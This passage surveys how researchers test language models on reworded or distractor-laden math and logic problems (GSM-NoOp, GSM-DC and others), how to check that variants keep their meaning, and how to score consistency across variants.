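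Ambiguity can't explain most of these errors, since hardly anyone would think a neighbour's shampoo or a stranger's shoe size affects the answer. Even off-topic sentences lowered the model's score by about 14 points.

But part of that loss may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They used only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same model and prompt scored about 60% on GSM8K development problems overall, so the 100 chosen problems probably included some that the model had solved partly by luck. Almost any change to the prompt would then have lowered the score. The researchers could have measured this drop by adding a harmless sentence without a number to each problem.

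The templates also produced some strange facts. In one variant, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The distractor is that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Jessica was 4 then, so he was 12, which makes him 14 when Claire was born. The distractor doesn't change the answer, but a careful reader might well stop to check it.

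### GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp by adding clauses that don't affect the answer to their GSM-Symbolic templates. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

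All the models in the table date from 2024. The first column of scores is for the templated problems without the extra clause.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The paper reports a drop of over 65 points for Phi-3-mini, but the baseline is the model's 83.7% on the original GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them, and called this a critical flaw.

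The kiwi example is fairly good support for treating the added clause as irrelevant, because the question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and small kiwis still count. However, the word "but" suggests that the clause qualifies the total.

Two other published examples are worse in this respect, because the irrelevant fact is part of the question. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The given prices are current, so he should pay 291 dollars, but o1-preview took off 10%. The word "assuming" normally introduces something the solver is supposed to use.

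The other question is how much more ten 9-dollar loaves cost than ten 3-dollar muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Donating food doesn't change what it cost, so the literal answer is 60 dollars. Both o1 models compared the costs of the remaining items and answered 39. That is wrong if the question is taken literally, but it's understandable to assume the donation was mentioned because it affects the answer.

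### Adding more distractors

GSM-IC adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. To test the effect of adding more, Yang and colleagues built GSM-DC, a set of generated problems in which they control the number of distractors and the number of solution steps.

The generator first draws a network of quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. It picks a path through the network as the solution and uses some of the quantities off that path as distractors. A template then turns each one into a sentence, such as "The number of each Arts Campus's T&T Supermarket equals 3." The distractors can't change the answer because nothing on the solution path depends on them.

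One study tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors (irrelevant facts), using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

These scores count a solution only if every equation in it is correct and uses only quantities that the model had already defined. Yang and colleagues report that the share of correct final answers also fell but stayed relatively high. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC uses remainders after division by 5, so in one published solution 4 × 4 = 1. Five worked examples showed the models the format, but the low scores with just one distractor suggest that the task was still hard for them. The main experiment always included at least one distractor, so it measures the effect of adding more distractors but not the effect of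 adding the first.

Yang and colleagues also report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors $m$,

$$E \propto m^{\delta},$$

with $\delta$ for Grok-3-Beta rising from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second figure is hard to square with the scores above. Grok's error rate went from 57% to 81% as $m$ went from 1 to 15, which gives $\delta = \ln(81/57)/\ln 15 \approx 0.13$. With $\delta = 0.49$, an error rate of 57% would have almost quadrupled, which is impossible. The decline with more distractors is clear enough, but the claim that it is much steeper for longer solutions needs better support.

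*QMFOL* tests deduction with 2,880 problems, each containing 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractor rules. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting were among the more robust of the eight models tested, which include several from 2026. Irrelevant rules can therefore still make deduction harder for recent models, at least in quantity. A solver has to search for the rules that connect, and every rule that shares a predicate with the others adds a path to try, so some loss of accuracy would be natural for any solver with limited time.

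Hoppe and colleagues added much less, with one, two or four sentences per problem. They compared models that reasoned in ordinary language with models that translated the problem into formulas for a theorem prover. The noise affected the translating approach. This makes sense, because a sentence such as "It is 21 km from Karimnagar, on the highway from Karimnagar to Peddapa" is easy to ignore but awkward to write as a formula. (The prompt also warned the models about irrelevant details, which may have made them easier to ignore.)

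### Models that reason at length

The evidence from small models is mixed on whether writing a long chain of thought makes distractors matter less. It could help by giving the model more chances to identify a fact as irrelevant.

Al Nazi and colleagues added distractors to arithmetic problems in Bangla and tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, lost 14 to 20 points of accuracy. On one set of problems, Qwen3 8B fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, and its average output grew from about 2,070 tokens to about 3,660. Most of the models without extended reasoning did worse, losing up to 40.7 points. Of the three kinds of distractor, quantities belonging to someone else caused the most errors.

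These drops are probably larger than a single distractor would cause, because the problems had 2.7 irrelevant quantities on average. The reasoning models also had a limit of 7,168 tokens and their outputs averaged more than 3,500, so some answers may have been cut off and counted as failures even if the reasoning was sound. The models were small and the problems were in Bangla, so the results are weak evidence of how large models would perform in English.

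By contrast, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context made models' reasoning shorter. The study tested somewhat larger open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on competition mathematics. In one condition, a long irrelevant text came before the problem. The models briefly dismissed the text and moved on, and the researchers saw no sign that its content had confused the models.

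The type of distractor probably explains the difference. A passage on an unrelated subject is easier to rule out than a detail about a cousin's pencils in a problem about pencils. This fits the GSM-IC results, in which on-topic sentences lowered accuracy the most. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model gave more attention to the distractor when it answered such problems wrongly, though this doesn't show which caused which.

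### Re-testing GSM-NoOp

A March 2026 re-test of GSM-NoOp addressed the problem of ambiguous clauses. The testers ran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. Apple, where the original researchers worked, never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the testers had to make new ones.

The study used 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each of the 100 templates. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one distractor for each question, following the original paper's three published examples and instructions to avoid ambiguity. Removing malformed distractors left 945 questions. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 then labelled every distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.

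GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) to be truly irrelevant. On the full set, the testers found almost exactly the same drop as the original paper. On the 117, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The other auditor judged 36% of the clauses irrelevant, and the drops on those were not distinguishable from zero either.

The GPT-4o result matters most because GPT-4o was in the original study, and its drop also disappeared with the filtered clauses. If the drop had disappeared only for newer models, the simplest explanation would be that models have improved since 2024. For GPT-4o at least, the choice of clauses seems to matter more than the model's age.

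The re-test has several weaknesses, however:

- Nobody outside the original team can tell how similar the new clauses are to the old ones. A similar overall drop is some evidence that they are, but different clauses could produce the same drop.
- The auditors often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.32. "Truly irrelevant" therefore depends a good deal on the auditor.
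- With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, sampling error alone is roughly 4 points either way. The result rules out a drop of 30 points but not one of 3. The second auditor's larger set, about 340 questions, narrows this to between 2 and 3 points.
- The filter may have removed fair clauses that models find hard.

The last of these is the most serious. In one published example of a rejected clause, a review finds that three of Qasim's basketball shots were worth 2 points each, not 3. That changes his score, so rejecting the clause was right. But in another, some items were on sale for 12 euros each last month, and a third gives the weight of the same bags last season. Neither changes a current price or weight, so a careful reader could ignore both. If the models failed on clauses like these, the filter hid real mistakes.

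Using language models as auditors makes this more likely. A clause that leads GPT-4o to change its answer may have the same effect on GPT-5.5, which would then label the clause ambiguous. Removing such clauses would leave the ones that models handle easily, which would almost guarantee that no drop appears.

Some misleading clauses remained, though. One offers 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about fewer than 50. A model that multiplies whenever a discount is mentioned, as Mirzadeh and colleagues described, would get this problem wrong.

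This acceptance rate is much lower than that of Al Nazi and colleagues, who kept about 98% of their distractors after checks by GPT-4.1 and a native speaker with mathematical training. Their automated check was whether the answer stayed the same. The re-test's auditors applied a much stricter condition, also rejecting clauses that a reasonable solver might use in the calculation. Testing human readers could settle how much stricter the condition should be. If most people answer 190 to the kiwi problem, the added clause is fair, even if a model auditor rejects it.

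### A matched control

A distractor makes the problem longer, usually adds a number, and may suggest an extra step in the calculation. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects with matched controls in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*.

The researchers also had to recreate GSM-NoOp. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. For each chosen clause, they then wrote a matching one for a control set, GSM-Filler, using the same number in a neutral description that has no bearing on the calculation. They padded the shorter version with words such as "indeed" until the two prompts were equally long. A second control, GSM-Filler-DF, has no digits.

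For (A), a set of this kind could look like this:

| Version | Added sentence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No digits | A local town bus stops right outside the pencil shop. | Length |
| Same number | The number 5 bus stops right outside the pencil shop. | Length and a number |
| No-op clause | 5 of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest. | Length, a number and a reason to subtract |

Each sentence has ten words, and the answer is always 29. If a model does worse on the last version than on the second, neither length nor the number 5 can be the reason.

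The paper's appendix reports accuracy for three open models from 2024, all using a chain of thought. The figures below show the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the problems without an added clause. The last column shows the gap between the no-op clause and the filler with the same number.

| Model | No digits | Same number | No-op clause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
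| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 13.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0% without a clause, 94.1% with the digit-free filler, 89.8% with the filler with the number, and 78.0% with the no-op clause. Extra text alone barely lowered the scores of any of the three models, while an irrelevant number in a neutral sentence lowered them by 2 to 8 points. Nobody would think that a bus number affects how many pencils Mara keeps, so if the fillers are as neutral as intended, this smaller loss is good evidence of real distraction in these models.

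Most of the drop came from what the clause suggests. Qu and Gomes trace it to the part of the model's processing that plans which operations to use. But a clause can suggest an extra operation because it is tempting or because it is ambiguous, and the filler removes both. The person who chose the clauses wanted plausible distractors, and could easily have favoured ones that the re-test's auditors would have rejected. Each template also had only one clause, so the 5,000 problems in each set contain at most 100 different clauses, and a few ambiguous ones could account for a good part of the gap.

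To help separate the two explanations, the tester could keep the clause but state that it doesn't change the count: "5 of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest, but they still count." A model that subtracted 5 only because the original wording was ambiguous should now answer 29, so if it still subtracts 5, ambiguity doesn't explain the error.

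## Checking that a variant still asks the same question

A careless synonym, a reversed rule or an ambiguous distractor can change a variant's correct answer. A model that answers both the source and the variant correctly then looks inconsistent. Testers can check for this with methods ranging from a similarity score, which takes milliseconds, to a logic solver, but no single check is enough.

### How a few broken variants distort a result

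Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variants, of which 5% are broken, meaning they no longer ask the original question. The model changes its answer on 80% of the broken variants, because their correct answer has usually changed, and on 2% of the sound ones. That gives 50 × 0.80 = 40 changed answers from broken variants and 950 × 0.02 = 19 from sound ones. The tester sees 59 changed answers, or 5.9%, which is almost three times the true rate of 2%. About two thirds of these apparent failures come from the tester's mistakes.

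In general, if a share $b$ of the variants is broken and the model flips on a share $f_b$ of the broken variants and $f_s$ of the sound ones, the share of flips that are false alarms is

$$\frac{b f_b}{b f_b + (1-b) f_s}.$$

With $f_b$ still at 80%, this gives:

| Broken variants | False alarms if the model flips on 2% of sound variants | False alarms if it flips on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 4% |
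| 5% | 68% | 17% |
| 10% | 82% | 31% |

Broken variants therefore matter most when the model is good. We may learn very little about a strong model from a set of variants that was clean enough to test a weak one.

False alarms are common. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, three of the researchers read more than 900 reported failures and judged only 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was the rewriting step. For example, a rule that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind these tests, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and the kind of change. The tested models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are old, but testing newer ones wouldn't fix a bad rewrite.

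Rerunning the test doesn't expose these false alarms either. The researchers ran each failing test ten times in total. Among the failures checked by hand, 46% of those caused by a bad rewrite recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real ones. This makes sense because a model that correctly gives a different answer to a different question will keep doing so.

### Similarity scores

The cheapest check uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$,

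$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 between their original questions and the versions with typos, extra spaces and similar changes, and take this as support for the claim that the meaning survived.

A high word-overlap score is weak evidence that the question is unchanged, because reversing a rule changes its meaning but keeps nearly every word. The table compares three versions of (B) with the source, using the measure from Faghih and colleagues described earlier.

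| First premise of the version | Words shared with the source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All guides at the museum speak Greek. (the rest also reworded) | 79% | False |
| Anyone who does not speak Greek is not a guide at the museum. | 89% | False |
| Everyone who speaks Greek is a guide at the museum. | 95% | Unknown |

The broken version has the highest overlap. Embeddings capture more than shared words, but they mostly reflect a text's topic, and a rule and its converse have the same topic.

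An experiment by Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, shows that a high cosine doesn't guarantee that a reworded question still asks the same thing. They searched for rewordings that stop a model from answering faithfully from a given document. One search method swaps individual words and discards any candidate whose cosine with the original falls below a threshold. A language model then judged whether the rewordings that caused apparent failures still asked the same question. Even with the threshold at 0.99, it rejected 75% of these rewordings for one small model and 80% for another. (The paper's table lists 60% and 67% because it divides by all the questions instead of by the apparent failures.) The percentages imply only about 12 to 15 questions per model, but the judge rejected at least 85%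 at every lower threshold.

A similarity score can catch gross errors, such as a rewriting model returning a solution instead of a question, but it can't show that a variant is equivalent to the original.

### Rule checks on numbers, units and negations

A program can compare the parts of a problem that must stay the same. Zhang and Guo checked that every number, currency symbol, unit, question word and question mark in the source was still in the variant. This kind of check reliably catches a change from "3 boxes" to "13 boxes", or the omission of a brother and his 7 pencils.

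This check doesn't test how the parts fit together. In the earlier example where Mara gives away 7 pencils and then buys 3 boxes of 12, every number is still there, but 36 has become a reasonable answer. Zhang and Guo used only this check for their reordered variants, so those variants could contain errors of the same kind.

Counting negations has a similar problem. The version with the reversed rule would pass because it has one "not", as does the source of (B). The sound version about people who don't speak Greek has three, so it would fail. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to recheck a variant, but not to delete it automatically.

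### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference classifier predicts whether one text follows from another. Two statements are equivalent when each entails the other, so running the classifier in both directions tests for equivalence. A discount for anyone who buys at least 36 pencils entails a discount for anyone who buys more than 36, but not the other way round, so the two-way test catches this change. It should also catch the reversed rule in (B), where neither statement entails the other.

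The tester has to adapt the test to the kind of variant:

- A question is neither true nor false, so "Is Ivo a guide at the museum?" has to become "Ivo is a guide at the museum".
- The tester must undo any renaming first, since a renamed statement doesn't follow from the original.
- A variant with a distractor contains more than its source, so only the variant should entail the source. The ambiguous "5 of the pencils are broken" passes this one-way test too.

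The classifier can also be wrong. Its training data may contain the cues described earlier, such as "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. It may also fail to tell a rule from its converse, which is the kind of reasoning the test is meant to measure. Faghih and colleagues combined a classifier with language-model judges, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. In a stricter version, they kept a paraphrase only if every judge accepted it. Requiring agreement lets through fewer broken variants but discards more sound ones.

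### A language model with a written rubric

A language model can read both versions and apply written criteria. Under the rubric used by Sharma and colleagues, a new question passes only if it and the original entail each other, it adds nothing irrelevant and omits nothing important, technical terms keep their meaning, and the correct answer is the same. In the rubric's example, a question about ratios is similar to one about percentage shares but not equivalent. For (A) and (B), a tester could also check that no rule has been replaced by its converse, that "at least" and similar words keep their meaning, and that events happen in the same order.

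The judge has to be able to apply the rubric. Zhang and Guo gave a 7-billion-parameter model the source, the variant and the reference answer, and asked whether correct solutions to both would give the same answer. The model would often have to solve the problem to tell, and a model that size may struggle with competition mathematics. They report that a second judge agreed with the first only moderately (a kappa of 0.50) on 1,486 decisions. But those decisions cover all five kinds of change, and the equivalence judge checked only two of them. The kappa therefore probably measures agreement on whether two answers matched, so the error rate of the equivalence check is unknown.

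Other studies did compare their equivalence checks with human judgments. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked annotators whether pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing". Its pair counts match those of Faghih and colleagues on all three datasets it covers, so the two studies probably share one set of annotations.

| Checker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Sharma and colleagues | 150 questions from their searches | Two annotators confirmed 82% and 89% of the variants it accepted |
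| Automatic pipeline, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | 380 pairs of GSM8K questions | Annotators agreed with it on 97.7% |
| GPT-5, Romanou and colleagues | Typos, deleted words, merged words and split words | Experts agreed with it on 94% |
| GPT-4o, Romanou and colleagues | Its own paraphrases | Same rating out of 5 as the experts on 83% |

The annotators checked paraphrases that the pipeline had already accepted and found 97.7% of them sound, so about 2.3% were broken. Even at that rate, nearly half of all flips would be false alarms in the earlier calculation, where the model flips on 2% of sound variants.

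The GPT-5 result may also be weaker than it appears. GPT-5 flagged only five of 2,400 questions as changed in meaning, mostly where an edit had damaged an expression such as "greater than" or removed a small word like "of". If it accepts almost everything and experts disagree with it 6% of the time, the experts must have rejected close to 6% of the questions, about thirty times GPT-5's rate. The expert sample may have been harder, though, or may have included deliberately damaged items, as the researchers' paraphrase ratings did.

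In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the two annotators agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge. Kappa was 0.63 between the annotators, and 0.68 and 0.64 between the judge and each annotator. The judge could perhaps replace one of the annotators, but the disagreement arises partly because people read the same rubric differently. A tester who wants a clear error rate needs criteria that two people can apply with nearly the same result.

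### Human review

People notice when a sentence suggests something it doesn't strictly say, so they are the best check on distractors in story problems. They are less reliable at comparing two similar texts. Someone who has just read "every guide speaks Greek" can easily miss that a variant states the converse, "everyone who speaks Greek is a guide", and people often accept a converse as if it followed from the original.

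A better method is to have reviewers solve the variant without seeing the source or the expected answer. If a reviewer answers "can't tell" to the reversed version of (B), the error is obvious. This takes longer than comparing texts, but it tests whether the old answer is still correct, which the scoring depends on.

At least two people should review each variant in the sample. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, five annotators divided up the pairs and only one judged each pair, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. Romanou and colleagues had three experts, who agreed on 89% of the questions with typos and similar changes. Romanou and colleagues also added deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the total, to check that the annotators were using the whole scale.

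### Solvers and computed answers

A logic solver can compute the exact label for a deduction problem. To test whether the premises entail a statement, it searches for a situation in which all the premises are true and the statement is false. If none exists, the statement follows. With the reversed rule in (B), the solver finds one situation in which Ivo is a guide who doesn't speak Greek and another in which he isn't a guide, so the label is Unknown.

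The solver can also check that each set of premises entails every premise in the other. This is stricter than comparing labels, so it catches a change from "at least 36" to "more than 36" even if Mara buys 40 pencils and the label stays the same.

For arithmetic, the equivalent check is a short program. Someone translates the variant of (A) into `3 * 12 - 7`, runs it, and compares the result with 29.

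These checks are exact, but only for the formula or program. If a language model turned a formula into English to make the variant, running the solver on the original formula doesn't check the English. The tester needs someone or something that hasn't seen the original formula to translate the English back into a formula. For a story problem, a person also has to decide whether a detail such as some pencils being broken changes which pencils should be counted.

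### The audit of LGMT

Zhou and colleagues used a solver to remove source problems with contradictory premises from one of their three benchmarks. After running the models, they checked the translation from formulas to English in a random sample of 360 of the 4,613 reported failures. GPT-5.4 compared each variant with its formula and flagged 54 as possibly wrong. People then examined those 54 and found semantic drift in 4. A misread output caused one more false report, for a total of 5 in 360, or 1.38%.

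That figure is probably too low. People checked only the flagged cases, so the other 306 rest on GPT-5.4's judgment, and nobody measured how often it misses an error. If 5% of the 306 were broken, there would be about 15 more false reports, and the rate would be roughly four times as high. People cleared most of what GPT-5.4 flagged, so it raised many false alarms, but it could still have missed real errors.

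The audit also couldn't detect errors in the formulas themselves, such as the missing fact in the text-summarization example. Its definition counts that case as a real failure of the model.

It would have helped a lot if two people had solved a random 100 of the 306 unflagged variants from the English alone and compared their answers with the source's label. If they had found no errors, the true error rate among the unflagged variants would very likely be under 3%.

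### Keeping only the variants that a model gets right

A quick way to reduce the share of broken variants is to run a strong model on all the variants and keep those it answers as expected. Suppose the model gives the expected answer to 90% of the 950 sound variants and 20% of the 50 broken ones. The tester keeps 855 sound variants and 10 broken ones, so the broken share falls from 5% to 1.2%.

But the filter also removes 95 sound variants that its own model found hard. Suppose the tested model fails on 100 of the 950 sound variants, and 60 of those are among the 95. Its measured failure rate on sound variants then drops from 10.5% to 4.7%, although the model hasn't changed. The more alike the two models are, the more of the tested model's failures the filter removes.

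*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in grammar tests, where each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. The model auditors in the GSM-NoOp re-test may also have made the distractors easier.

An unexpected answer from a strong model is still a good reason for a person to check the variant. The person should also check some variants that got the expected answer, because a model can give that answer to a broken variant by luck.

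### Searching for variants that make a model fail

Some tests generate many rewordings of each problem and keep one that changes the model's answer. Rewordings that no longer ask the same question change the answer most reliably, so this method tends to select them.

With the same numbers as before, a random candidate has a 5.9% chance of causing a flip. If the tester tries 50 candidates per problem and their results are independent, about 95% of problems will have at least one apparent failure. When the search stops at the first flip, two thirds of these failures come from broken variants. The tester could therefore report that 95% of problems have an equivalent rewording that makes the model fail, even if the model flips on only 2% of sound variants.

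Sharma and colleagues checked the winning candidates after the search, which helps, but a search can also find candidates that the checker wrongly accepts. One of their methods heavily penalises any candidate the equivalence judge rejects, which steers the search towards candidates the judge accepts, whether or not they are equivalent. The judge's error rate on ordinary paraphrases therefore no longer applies to the candidates the search finds.

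Some of their published examples do seem to change the question. One replaces "total number of shares" with "total number per share", and the model reasonably replies that it can't answer from the document. Another rewords a question about who a company's competitors are to ask which companies compete with it and belong to the same industry, although the quoted part of the document describes its competitors only by type.

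A search can show that a failure exists, once somebody has confirmed by hand that the variant still asks the same question, but not how often ordinary rewording causes failures.

### A short protocol

Testers should check the variants before running the model on them. If they check only the variants the model got wrong, they will remove the broken variants that lowered its score and keep those that raised it.

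The checker also shouldn't be the model that wrote the variants, since a model that misreads "at least" while rewriting may misread it again while checking. Published studies often use the same model for both. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write and rate their paraphrases, though experts also rated a sample. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of contamination, used GPT-4o to write variants of test problems, supply their answers and filter the results.

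A workable procedure is:

1. For each kind of variant, write down what must stay the same and what the correct answer should be.
2. Run the rule checks, and repair or review whatever fails.
3. Have a model that neither wrote the variants nor will take the test apply the rubric, without seeing the expected answer.
4. Where possible, compute the answer with a solver or program, starting from the variant's English.
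5. Mix in some deliberately broken variants, such as converses and changed quantifiers, and record how many the checks catch.
6. Have two people independently solve every disputed variant and a random sample of the accepted ones. With no errors in 300, the broken share is very likely below 1%.
7. Fix the final set, then run the tested model. If an error turns up later, correct every variant of that kind, including those the model got right.

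## Scoring a model across a set of variants

Once a model has answered every version of every problem, its results form a grid. Suppose a tester has four yes/no problems like (B), each in four versions, and marks right answers 1 and wrong answers 0:

| Problem | Source | Reworded | Renamed | Distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
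| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The common measures give very different pictures of these 16 answers:

| Measure | What it tells the tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | How often the model is right over all versions | 9/16 = 56% |
| Drop from the source | How much the score falls on the variants | 75% − 50% = 25 points |
| Flip rate, by pair | How often a single variant changes the answer | 3/12 = 25% |
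| Flip rate, by problem | How often at least one variant changes the answer | 2/4 = 50% |
| Consistency rate, same answer | How often the model answers all versions alike | 2/4 = 50% |
| Consistency rate, all correct | How often the model gets every version right | 1/4 = 25% |
| Worst-variant accuracy | How the model does on the kind of change that hurts it most | 1/4 = 25% |

Studies use the same names for different measures. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical image models, counts a flip if any paraphrase changes the answer, which would give a flip rate of 50% here. Faghih and colleagues compare the source answer with the majority answer across the paraphrases, so only problem 3 would count, giving 25%. Some studies express the drop as a share of the source score, so 25 points becomes 33%.

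Worst-variant accuracy is ambiguous too. It can mean the accuracy in the lowest column of the grid, as above, or the accuracy when each problem is scored by its worst version, which is the share of problems answered correctly in every version. Both are 25% here. If the model had missed problem 2 on the rewording instead of the distractor, every variant column would be at 50%, so the first figure would rise to 50% and the second would still be 25%.

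### Agreement and accuracy

Strong models often score only slightly lower on the variants than on the source problems. *InvariantBench*, which has 1,200 source problems, reports drops of 1% to 5% for these models. Because a small drop can hide many flips, and a low flip rate can hide many errors, Jiang and Zhai sort pairs of prompts into three groups: both right ($R$), both wrong ($D$) and exactly one right ($U$). Mean accuracy is then $R + U/2$, and for yes/no questions the rate of agreement is $R + D$. GPT-5-mini got both prompts right in 54.6% of pairs, both wrong in 12.6% and exactly one right in about a third.

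High agreement can come from a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer. In one version of their test, Qwen3.5-9B agreed with itself on 91% to 98% of pairs about lines of 8 to 32 people, but it was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "yes". To allow for this, Jiang and Zhai calculate the agreement that the model's habits would produce by chance. If it answers "yes" with frequency $y$, that is $y^2 + (1-y)^2$, or 90.5% for a model that says "yes" 95% of the time. The corrected score is

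$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The drop from source score to variant score can mislead on its own. After the same model was fine-tuned on other ordering problems, its drop shrank from 6.5 points to 0.6, but its agreement also fell, from 64.6% to 57.2%.

### Rerunning the same prompt

A flip rate means little without a baseline from rerunning the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between such runs prediction noise.

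The baseline should include reruns of the variant as well as the source. Suppose a model answers a yes/no problem correctly with probability $s$ in the source wording and $v$ in the variant, and its runs are independent. The two versions then get different answers with probability $s(1-v) + v(1-s)$. Two runs of the source differ with probability $2s(1-s)$, and two runs of the variant with probability $2v(1-v)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates leaves

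$$s(1-v) + v(1-s) - \big[s(1-s) + v(1-v)\big] = (s-v)^2.$$

The excess is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference to the model's chance of being right. With $s = 0.9$ and $v = 0.7$, the flip rate is 34% and the rerun rates are 18% and 42%, which average 30%, so the excess is 4 points. A tester who reran only the source would subtract 18 points and report an excess of 16 points.

Reruns show whether a change to the prompt matters at all. To find out whether one kind of change matters more than others, the tester also needs to compare it with a plain rewording that alters about as much of the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the result is little evidence of sensitivity to gender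 in particular. A tester should make the same comparison before attributing changed answers to renaming.

### Missing and misread answers

If a model answers problem (A) with "Mara keeps 29 of the 36 pencils", a script that takes the last number records 36 instead of 29. A variant that only makes this phrasing more likely will then seem to cause arithmetic errors. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from rigid answer matching and similar scoring methods.

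Sometimes a reply contains no answer to extract. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a prompt that asked for the answer in a box and showed the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. With that wording, 43.8% of Qwen3-8B's replies repeated the placeholder. This is a real effect of the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model could solve the problems.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts missing answers. Jiang and Zhai limited replies to 20 tokens, and Gemma-4-31B often began to reason instead of answering. With lines of 128 people, it did this on 29% of the source prompts and 84% of the restated ones. When both answers in a pair were readable, they agreed 96% to 98% of the time, but agreement was 14% to 44% when a missing answer counted as a disagreement.

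Models can still run out of tokens before answering when the limit is longer. With reasoning on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.0% on the source prompts and 79.1% on the restated ones. Among the answers it finished, it scored 100.0% and 99.6%, so nearly all of the 8-point drop came from running out of tokens. A tester should therefore record "no answer" separately from "wrong" and report scores both with and without the missing answers.

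Very short replies are also worth counting separately. Hao and colleagues did this for flips in which the solution to the variant had fewer than 200 characters or was less than a quarter as long as the correct solution to the original. When Claude Opus 4 was given misleading variable names, 63% of its flips were of this kind, which suggests that most came from incomplete attempts rather than mathematical mistakes.

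### The number of variants

A consistency rate that requires every version to be correct falls as the tester adds versions, even if none of them is harder. If a model answers each version correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $k$ right with probability $p^k$:

| Accuracy on each version | 1 version | 3 versions | 6 versions | 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86.0% | 63.6% | 40.5% | 4.9% |
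| 95% | 95.0% | 85.7% | 73.5% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 81.8% |

Real errors aren't independent. If a model has 95% accuracy across six versions of each problem, its consistency rate, the share of problems it answers correctly in every version, can be as high as 95% if it fails every version of the same few problems, or as low as 70% if no two errors fall on the same problem. Consistency rates are comparable only when they cover the same number of versions, and each is best compared with $p^k$, the rate expected from independent errors at accuracy $p$ over $k$ versions.

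In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the source problems correctly but was consistent across all versions on only 60.3%. At 98.9% accuracy, it would get five independent versions all right about 95% of the time, so it must have been less accurate on the variants than on the source problems. Its consistency was 98.7% for changes to the passive voice but 72.4% for contraposition. Turning on reasoning raised its consistency across all versions to 85.4%, and o4-mini reached 96.9%.

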